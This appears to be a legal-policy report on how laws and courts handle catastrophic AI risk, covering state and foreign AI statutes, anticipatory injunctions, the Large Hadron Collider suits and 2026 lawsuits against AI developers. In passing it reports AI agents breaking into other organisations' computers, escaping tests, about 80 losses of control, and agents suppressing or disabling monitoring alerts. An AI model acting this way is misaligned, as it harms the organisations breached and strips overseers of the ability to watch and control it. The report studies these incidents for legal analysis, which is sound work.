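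Attempts to displace state AI laws began before Congress had passed a comparable law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to establish a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law.

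When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Members of Congress have since proposed powers that the states lack, such as the Frontier Act's power to suspend a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk. If such a law also displaced the states' rules, officials could suspend development, but companies' reporting duties might disappear, leaving officials with fewer ways to learn that a catastrophe was imminent.

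### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

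The company that provides such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, such as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. None of the three American definitions mentions whether a harm can be undone.

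The European Commission's powers require different degrees of concern. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can ask for documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

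Oddly, the act uses more demanding wording for the milder measure. A provider would argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence to recall a model as to require better filters, and a court would probably agree, because EU measures must be proportionate. The Pfizer judgment's rule against acting on mere conjecture would also apply. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so no established practice or case law shows how much evidence it needs.

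### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it disobeys. The minister cannot issue such an order to a developer that has followed the act's rules, even if its model is dangerous.

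China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI set no comparable threshold for catastrophe. They mainly concern unlawful content and data handling rather than mass death, and they require a security assessment of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can suspend a service after a serious or uncorrected breach, a power that officials in the American states lack.

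### The laws compared

| Law | Size of harm | Probability word | Time word | Duty triggered | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | "Imminent", only for 24-hour reports | Publish and follow a framework, assess risks, report incidents | None |
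| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Same, plus a disclosure statement | None based on risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Same as New York, plus yearly audits | None based on risk |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | "Unreasonable" | "Imminent", only for fines | Take reasonable care, and do not release at unreasonable risk | Court injunction |
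| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed figure | "Reasonably foreseeable", or "serious and substantiated concern" to require mitigation | None | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | No fixed figure | None | None | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Minister can order a violation to stop |

### A slow harm with no single incident

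If an AI agent acting without supervision stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over two years, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the American threshold. The developer would argue that these were 2,000 incidents, each far below the threshold, and the state would argue that they were a single incident because they had one cause. Either side could win, because the statutes do not define "single incident".

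Slow loss of control is harder to fit within the American definition, because it could happen without any system evading its developer's control or doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In that case, no incident would meet the definition, regardless of how many people eventually suffered.

Delay alone is less of an obstacle. If a model helped someone release a carcinogen on one day and more than 50 people died of cancer over the next thirty years, the deaths would arise from a single incident. American courts treat delayed illness similarly under the waste statute. A state could cover more slow harms by replacing "a single incident" with "one or more related incidents", though this would not cover a loss of control that involved no incident.

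The EU definition is much better suited to slow harm because it includes foreseeable effects on society as a whole. A provider might have to assess gradual loss of control even if no serious incident had occurred. But the Commission would still need evidence that a particular model was contributing to it, and frontier developers' usual tests don't measure that contribution.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death

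Suppose that a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year. Under the British limit line for industrial accidents, the tolerated frequency for an event that kills 100,000 people would be 1 in 10 million a year. The developer's estimate is 10,000 times that limit.

In California, New York or Illinois, the first dispute would be whether this risk is "material". The definition already sets a minimum size of harm, so the developer could argue that "material" must set a minimum probability and that 0.1% is too low. The state has the better argument. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Justice Stevens also suggested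 in the Benzene case that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant, although he was writing about the risk to one person.

Even if the state won, the developer would only have to assess the risk, publish a summary and follow its own framework, and it could release the model if the framework allowed it. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a judge to forbid the release as an unreasonable risk. In the EU, the Commission could require stronger safeguards or a recall if the estimate had a scientific basis.

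The American laws would still create a record that could be used in later suits under older laws. A developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen an epidemic if its own published summary put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

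## Court orders against harm that has not yet happened

The California, New York and Illinois AI statutes require frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks, but they do not let a judge halt a model for being dangerous. Anyone who wants a court to halt one before it hurts people has to ask for an anticipatory injunction, an order against a harm that has not yet happened. English lawyers call this a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction. Most of the case law is about waste heaps, unstable ground and trespassers, but in 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop a physics experiment that they thought might destroy the Earth.

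### What a claimant has to show

Suppose the neighbours of a chemical store want a judge to act before its corroded tank bursts. They have to identify a legal wrong, because fear alone doesn't give them a claim. They can argue that the owner is about to commit a nuisance, since a burst would poison their land. They then need evidence that the burst is likely enough and soon enough to justify an order now. They also have to show that money paid afterwards would be an inadequate remedy, which is roughly what lawyers mean by irreparable harm. If they show all this, the judge weighs the harm an order would do against the harm of waiting, and chooses the terms of any order. The judge might let the store stay open if the owner replaces the tank.

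A full trial can take years, so claimants often ask first for a temporary order, called a preliminary injunction. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), an American judge can hear the request as soon as ten days after the defendant gets notice, and the order can last until the trial ends.

Temporary orders can be financially risky for the claimant. English courts normally require the claimant to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, and American federal judges usually require security for the same purpose. Few residents' groups could cover the cost of idling a frontier developer's data centres, though American judges sometimes accept a token sum in public-interest cases.

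### England, from a paper mill to protesters

In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker who needed clean water from the River Irwell sought a court order against an alkali manufacturer that was piling up waste on the bank upstream. Within a few years, the heap would begin to ooze a noxious liquid. Mr Justice Pearson said the paper maker had to prove imminent danger and very substantial damage, perhaps even irreparable damage. He refused the order because the manufacturer could keep the liquid out of the river with proper care, and someone might find a way to make it harmless before it began to flow. The paper maker could sue again if the danger became more pressing.

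That answer was sensible for a river, because there would be some warning of the liquid and the mill could survive a few days of harm, but it is a poor answer for a harm that happens all at once and leaves nobody able to sue again.

English judges have since become less rigid. In the 1970s case *Hooper v. Rogers*, a landowner had cut a track into a steep slope, and erosion would eventually undermine a farmhouse. The Court of Appeal declined to set a fixed standard of probability. It took "imminent" to mean that the claimant must not come to court too early, so a slow process already under way could qualify. *Don't even think about it…* (Dobson, 2025) gives the modern test as what is fair and just in all the circumstances.

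In *Vastint Leeds v. Persons Unknown* (2018), the High Court set out two questions for deciding whether to grant an order against future harm. The first is whether there is a strong probability that the defendant will infringe the claimant's rights. The second is whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate even if the claimant got an emergency order as soon as the infringement began. A claimant who feared an AI-assisted epidemic would have a strong case on the second question, because a court order cannot recall a virus once it is released, but would probably fail on the first.

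Many recent English cases involve protesters, whose intentions are easier to prove. Cooley's *High Court Endorses Seven Principles for Securing Precautionary Injunctions* describes one in which people broke into the University of Brighton's offices in May 2023, and the university won a final order against further occupation. In *HS2 Ltd & SSfT v Persons Unknown & Ors*, which concerned protests against a high-speed railway, Mr Justice Julian Knowles treated the threshold as lower where defendants had already trespassed, because a court can infer that they will continue trespassing.

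By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents had repeatedly escaped from tests would be in a weaker position than the alkali manufacturer, who had not yet polluted anything. But a judge could infer from those escapes only that more intrusions of the same kind would follow, not a permanent loss of control.

### A chemical dump above a coal mine

A well-known American case on anticipatory nuisance began in 1977 in Wilsonville, Illinois, where a company was burying toxic waste in and beside the village. The trenches held cyanide, arsenic, mercury and PCBs (industrial chemicals that can damage the nerves and may cause cancer), mostly in steel drums. The site was above an abandoned coal mine, where miners had left about half the coal as pillars to hold up the ground. The village and the state sued, and after a 104-day trial the judge ordered the company to close the site, dig up the waste and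 remove it.

The two sides disagreed about what would happen. One engineer said that the ground would sink and crack, letting water into the trenches and chemicals out. He poured green dye into a crack in a nearby field to show how fast water could travel, and within 25 minutes the dye came out in a trench about ten feet away. A biochemist warned that chemicals from rotting drums might mix and explode, but he could not say when or how violently. The company's experts replied that any sinking would be slight and that the chemicals would not react.

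The company argued that a court may act only on a "dangerous probability" of injury. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that rule but upheld the order because it thought substantial injury was highly probable. It gave no weight to the company's state permits because the officials who issued them had relied on inaccurate data from the company. A court might likewise give no weight to a developer's compliance with an AI statute if the developer had given the regulator inaccurate test results.

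Wilsonville involved present as well as future harm. Trucks had already spilled chemicals on the main street, and residents complained of dust and of fumes that made them sick. The court concluded that the nuisance already existed and that only the worst of the damage was still to come.

Justice Ryan agreed with the result but would have applied a sliding scale, like the one the D.C. Circuit used for lead in petrol. He thought some harms are so devastating that a court should act even when they are uncertain. He wrote only for himself, and the majority's rule still required a high probability of harm.

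### When irreparable harm must be likely

Federal judges use a four-part test for preliminary injunctions. In the traditional version, which Vaughn sets out in *A Need for Clarity*, they consider the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, irreparable injury before then, the balance of harm between the two sides, and the public interest.

The US Supreme Court tightened this test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it might injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had said that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiffs had a strong case, but the Supreme Court said that irreparable harm must be likely. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training would have outweighed the harm to the animals anyway. A developer that supplied AI to the armed forces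 would probably make a similar argument about national security.

Irreversibility helps a plaintiff show that money would be an inadequate remedy. It can also help on the balance of harms, because a delay harms the defendant less than a permanent loss would harm everyone else. It does not help show that the harm is likely.

*Winter* requires a claimant to show that irreparable harm is likely. If a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help start an epidemic killing 100,000 people, the deaths would be irreparable, but on that estimate they are not likely, so a claimant trying to prevent them would fail the test. A claimant whose lawn is certain to be ruined by a neighbour's blocked drain would also fail, because money can repair the damage. The epidemic has by far the greater expected loss, but this does not change the result, because the test does not multiply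 the probability of harm by its severity.

Courts kept some flexibility after Winter v. NRDC. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that she did not read the decision as abolishing the sliding scale, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still allows a preliminary injunction when a plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the merits and the balance of harm tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely. Congress can set a lower threshold for a final order by statute, as it did for citizens who sue over dangerous waste.

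An older case, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), points the other way. As Johnson recounts, a railway in Kentucky sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused. He thought the ground would probably slip somewhat, but that a landslide would hit a passing train only by coincidence. The Sixth Circuit reversed him, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

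No court could follow those words literally, because almost every factory and road puts somebody's life at some risk. The facts were also less extreme than the language, since the ground was already expected to move and the trains ran below it every day. After *Winter*, the case is probably most useful to a plaintiff who can show that a dangerous process is under way and is unsure only whether people will be in its path.

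### Who may sue over a future harm

Before a federal court considers any of this, the plaintiff must have standing. He must show that he has a concrete injury of his own that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant is causing it, and that an order would help. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has distinguished between injunctions and damages. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a request for an injunction, but a risk that has not yet hurt anyone will not by itself support a claim for damages.

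*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the hardest decision for plaintiffs. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It noted that officials would first have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use the law at issue, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

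A lawsuit over AI and biological weapons would depend on a similar chain of other people's decisions. An attacker would have to choose the defendant's model, get past its filters, make the virus and release it.

A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the court accepted a "substantial risk" as an alternative. An anti-abortion group wanted to make statements about politicians that might break an Ohio law against false campaign claims. Here too, a past event made the future harm easier to prove. The group had already faced proceedings for similar statements, which made the threat of new ones credible.

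In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state argued that it would lose coastal land to rising seas because the agency refused to regulate vehicle emissions. The court gave the state special consideration because it was suing to protect its own territory. The court wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that an order would reduce that risk to some extent. This reasoning is less helpful than it looks to a plaintiff suing over AI risk, because in this case the sea had already risen, scientists could explain why, and the plaintiff was a state.

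The smallest risk in these cases comes from *NRDC v. EPA*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 2006. The agency had allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. A person's estimated lifetime chance of getting skin cancer as a result was about 1 in 200,000. The court found this enough for standing, partly because the environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, two to four of whom would be expected to get skin cancer. The group lost the case on the merits.

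The same judges had first dismissed the suit based on the annual risk, which was only about 1 in 14 million. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit tightened its test, requiring plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

An organisation can use its size to prove a scattered harm, as in the ozone case, but not a catastrophe that would kill all its members or none. If half a million members each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 92%. If an AI system instead has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, and otherwise kills no one, the chance that at least one member dies is still 1 in 200,000, however many members there are.

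The European Court of Human Rights required individual climate plaintiffs to be especially exposed to the danger. American federal courts are less strict on this point and can accept a widely shared injury if it is concrete, but a plaintiff suing over AI risk would have difficulty proving that the injury is imminent.

State courts can use looser standing rules, because the constitutional limit on standing binds only federal courts. Some states have adopted much the same requirements anyway, but California courts sometimes allow a citizen to enforce a public duty without any special stake, and North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that a plaintiff with a statutory right to sue need not show a factual injury. A state attorney general can usually sue over a public nuisance without showing that it threatens them personally. Even with standing, a plaintiff in Illinois would have to prove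 a high probability of harm to get the kind of order that Wilsonville won.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a claim about human extinction is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, a European research organisation, built it to smash subatomic particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. In March 2008, before it started up, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer.

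The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* proposed three ways in which the Large Hadron Collider might end the world, according to the ruling that dismissed their case (Gillmor, 2008). The collider might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might set off a runaway reaction through a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. The US government relied on CERN's safety review, which found no basis for any concern.

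The plaintiffs sued CERN and two US agencies that had helped pay for the machine. According to Johnson, treaties protect CERN from legal process in Switzerland and France, though he thought an American court could have heard a case against it. In August 2008 the plaintiffs asked for a permanent order against CERN, which they said had defaulted. The Swiss embassy told the court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint. The plaintiffs' case depended on a law that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action". Even if they had won completely, that law would have required the agencies only to study the danger and publish the results.

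Gillmor, the chief judge of the federal district court in Hawaii, dismissed the suit in September 2008 because the American role was too small. The agencies had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and a court in an earlier case had found 10% too little. The United States was also a non-voting observer at CERN, with no say in how the collider ran. Gillmor also held that the European precautionary principle, which the plaintiffs had cited, was not part of American law.

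The judge wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not intended the environmental law as a way to settle it in court. She did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, whether they had sued too late or whether any order could still have helped them.

In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that if a European machine destroyed the Earth, a missing American document would not be the cause.

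Critics also went to court in Europe. Tan, an editor of an American technology law journal, mentions a second group of critics led by the German chemist Otto Rössler. Opponents complained to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008, but the collider started up the next month without an order against it.

A German citizen living in Zurich asked Germany's courts to make the government use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the collider would cause the damage. The court said that a general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to explain how the harm might come about, however large she feared it would be. Otherwise, people could stop any research they disliked by predicting a large enough disaster.

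The German ruling came closest to addressing the substance of the case because it required some evidence for the claim before the scale of the disaster could count, like the EU court's rule against conjecture in the Pfizer case. But it decided only that this complainant had not met that requirement. No court heard experts from both sides and decided whether the collider was safe, or how great a risk of destroying the Earth is acceptable in a scientific experiment.

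A plaintiff suing over AI risks would have some advantages over Wagner. The main developers are American companies within reach of American courts, so the case would not depend on the role of a minor funder. The plaintiff could also meet the German requirement more easily for some harms. If a model gave useful help with a virus in testing, the plaintiff could describe each step from the model's answer to an outbreak. For sudden loss of control, the plaintiff could cite escaped agents as evidence for the early steps but would have to speculate about the later ones.

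### A plutonium-powered space probe

In 1997, eleven years before the collider ruling, the same federal court in Hawaii considered a smaller danger with better evidence. NASA was about to launch Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried about 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide to generate electricity. Opponents feared that the rocket might explode, or that the probe might burn up in the atmosphere when it swung back past Earth in 1999. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton*, they asked the court to stop the launch.

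NASA was responsible for its own mission, so the environmental law clearly applied. The agency had already published its study, which divided the flight into stages and estimated the chance and consequences of an accident at each. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during the fly-by at less than one in a million. The judge could therefore consider whether the agency had examined the danger properly. He refused to stop the launch because the opponents had not shown that NASA's examination was probably inadequate.

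Unlike the collider judge, he was able to rule on whether the agency had studied the risk, but the law he applied leaves the agency to decide whether to take it. The estimates existed because engineers had decades of experience with rockets and plutonium.

### Judging experts who all have a stake

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson considers what a judge should do if such a case gets past standing and jurisdiction. He starts from the problem that a judge could not check the physics. Even CERN's John Ellis seemed to doubt that well-educated physicists from other fields would understand the main safety paper. The judge also could not simply trust the specialists, because the collider's defenders had careers that depended on it and its critics were afraid for their lives.

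The usual ways of sorting good science from bad do not help much either. American judges ask whether a theory can be tested, but testing this one meant running the experiment that the plaintiffs wanted to stop. Judges also ask whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that the community had misjudged its own experiment.

Cost-benefit analysis fails in a different way, because its result depends on which numbers are chosen. Judge Richard Posner had applied it to an earlier American collider. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, discounted that to $500 trillion, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster in each of ten years. The total risk was therefore about one in a million, and the expected loss was $500 million. With benefits of $2.1 billion and other costs of $1.7 billion, the experiment had a net loss of $100 million. Johnson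 used other numbers that he considered just as reasonable and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero but infinite when it is one in a trillion.

He therefore proposes that the judge examine the people and the process behind the safety claim. The judge would ask four things:

- Could the underlying theory be wrong, because it is new or still changing quickly?
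- Could the scientists have made ordinary mistakes in their data, calculations or assumptions?
- Could group loyalty, sunk costs or tight schedules have led honest people to overlook a danger?
- Did the authors of the safety studies stand to gain from a favourable answer?

Serious enough doubts on any one of these could justify an order. A court is well equipped to investigate them because it can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

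On the first question, he traces how the case for the collider's safety kept changing.

| Year | Why black holes were said to be no threat | What happened to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Accelerators would be too weak to make them | In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider could make them if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | They would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN stopped resting its case on it |
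| 2008 | Some would grow too slowly to matter, and the survival of certain old stars rules out the others | It was still CERN's argument when Johnson wrote |

The argument from old stars relies on white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. Particles from space hit them at very high energies, so if such collisions made dangerous black holes, these stars should have vanished long ago. The safety paper used eight white dwarfs and cited a single set of observations for five of them.

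For ordinary mistakes, he borrows a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, so the true chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose experts put the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. If the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong. In 1954, American scientists left a reaction in the fuel out of their model of a hydrogen bomb test, so they expected 5 megatons and got 15.

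Johnson's evidence on the last two questions reflects just as badly on the physicists. Four physicists reviewed the safety of the earlier American collider, and three of them planned to run experiments on it. Under one set of assumptions, they calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000, which they called a comfortable margin. They revised their paper after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised it. CERN's own review depended on a panel of its employees, and the panel relied on work by one employee and one scientist who was about to become a visitor there. Johnson remarks that it would cause a scandal if a drug company tested its product this way.

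### The objection to Johnson's method

The main objection is that all this measures how far to trust the scientists, not how dangerous the experiment is. The formula requires the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and no amount of evidence about careers or group loyalty can supply that number. If that chance is only one in a trillion, the total stays at about one in a billion. Almost every large project has staff with something to lose, a schedule to keep and a theory that might change, so a determined opponent could raise doubts about nearly any of them.

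Johnson acknowledges that if courts stopped every experiment too complicated for a judge to follow, frivolous objectors could manipulate them. He asks judges to be more sceptical of new theories than old ones, and he declines to say whether the collider should have stopped. But he does not say how much doubt would justify an order. His approach is also hard to reconcile with *Winter*, which requires that irreparable harm be likely, because he concedes that a black-hole disaster was not.

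The German court's requirement would fix part of this. A judge could require a plausible account of how the harm would happen before examining anyone's motives, and then use the four questions to decide how much weight to give the defendant's reassurances. A legislature or a higher court would still have to set the required probability.

The method probably suits AI developers better than it suited CERN. Much of the evidence is about organisations, such as the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 and its leaders did not understand in July. Many employees own shares in the companies whose models they test, which is a clearer conflict of interest than a physicist's hope of a discovery. A judge would have to look just as closely at the plaintiffs' experts, some of whom have built careers on warning about AI.

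A court could also reduce its dependence on either side. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested that one team should assess an experiment as objectively as possible while another tries to prove that it is dangerous. That was difficult at CERN, where few people outside the project understood the physics and nobody could safely test the feared event. With AI, a judge could give two independent teams access to the model and have one try to get past its safeguards in a properly isolated system. The judge would learn more from their results about misuse, which people can test in parts, than about a loss of control that may appear only after release.

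## Lawsuits asking courts to halt advanced AI development

Since 2023, several plaintiffs have asked American courts to halt advanced AI development or set conditions on it. Two private suits against OpenAI did not lead to a halt. In 2026, Florida, a group of eight states, California and four nonprofit groups brought larger cases, and no court had ruled on their merits by late November. These plaintiffs have better evidence than the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. They also rely on public warnings from the companies' leaders.

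### Two early attempts

In 2023 a group of anonymous plaintiffs brought a proposed class action in a California federal court against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. They accused OpenAI of training its models on private information taken from millions of internet users. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they also wanted to freeze commercial access to the products and further development until OpenAI had set up a compensation fund, better cybersecurity and an independent council to approve new uses. They also asked for measures to stop the technology from surpassing human intelligence and harming people.

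These demands to halt development went far beyond the alleged privacy injury. If OpenAI had taken someone's data, a judge could have ordered it to delete the data or pay damages. But federal plaintiffs need standing for each order they seek, so to win a halt, even someone with a good privacy claim would have had to show that a superhuman model was about to hurt them.

In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. In an essay reposted by Today Headline, he explained that he wanted OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures the company itself had called for, including spending 20% of its computing power on safety research, as it had earlier promised. He sued for product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance (an unreasonable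 interference with a right shared by the public).

OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Federal courts refuse to decide a question if the Constitution leaves it to another branch or if judges have no legal standard to apply. In 2009 a federal judge in California used this doctrine to dismiss a claim by Kivalina, an Alaskan village that blamed energy companies' emissions for the erosion of its coast.

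The defence is strongest against a demand like the 20%, because no legal rule sets how much safety research is enough. It is weaker against a claim that a product is defective, since courts routinely decide such claims. It may also matter less in the 2026 cases, which are all in state courts. The federal doctrine does not bind those courts, though their judges can have similar reasons to leave a decision to legislators.

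### Florida's motion

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the suit after the state reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime. The state's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

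OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. His other requests are closer to ordinary consumer protection, such as keeping minors off ChatGPT and stopping false claims about its reliability. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

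Uthmeier cites the breach of Hugging Face, unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal, and warnings from people at OpenAI. He argues that the company's leaders have in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast". But a company's request for regulation doesn't give a state a legal claim, and OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry.

The standard of proof could be unusually favourable to Florida. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Uthmeier argues that under the state's consumer law he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which he can do by showing that he is likely to succeed on the merits. A private claimant would usually also have to prove irreparable harm. If the judge agrees, Florida might win by showing that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving anything about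 catastrophe. But the usual remedy for a misleading statement is to correct it, so a ban on developing models would be harder to justify on that basis.

### Eight states and self-improving models

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Most of these allegations concern injuries that users have already suffered, but the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

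This demand has much the same problem as the 2023 freeze. A judge who finds that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to harm himself has good reason to order changes to ChatGPT, but has learned little about models that help build their successors.

The wording is also hard to enforce. A company can be punished for disobeying an injunction, so the order must make clear what it forbids. Developers already use AI in their research, and they could dispute when a model becomes "self-improving". Researchers also have no agreed test of whether a model shares human values. If "ensure" means certainty, the states are asking for a guarantee that the German constitutional court thought no technology could offer.

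### California's narrower case

California's suit of 16 November, brought by Attorney General Rob Bonta, fits existing law better because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models and does not ask for a general halt. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, assured the public that it tested them under strict control, and then broke its own internal policies. The state says the breach of Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable, and OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

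The state has two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. The usual remedy for public nuisance is abatement, an order to end the nuisance. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld such an order against former makers of lead paint, partly because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state could use that case to show why OpenAI's knowledge matters. The comparison is weaker on harm, because the lead was already on people's walls.

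A court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by comparing the harm with the social value of the conduct. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK. This comparison is much easier than weighing catastrophe against the value of AI as a whole, because OpenAI could get most of the benefit of a test from a properly isolated one.

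The state also wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has reported roughly 80 losses of control. If a judge counted each one as a violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. Counting every misled customer would make the total far larger, but the injunction probably matters more to a company of this size.

### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

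On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the four groups want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model.

They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

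- letting AI systems develop better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement;
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that their developers may be unable to contain.

The claim about hacking has the clearest basis, because California already prohibits unauthorised access to computers. No California statute prohibits developing superintelligence, so the groups' challenge to it has to rely on public nuisance and on the state's general policy of promoting safe frontier AI.

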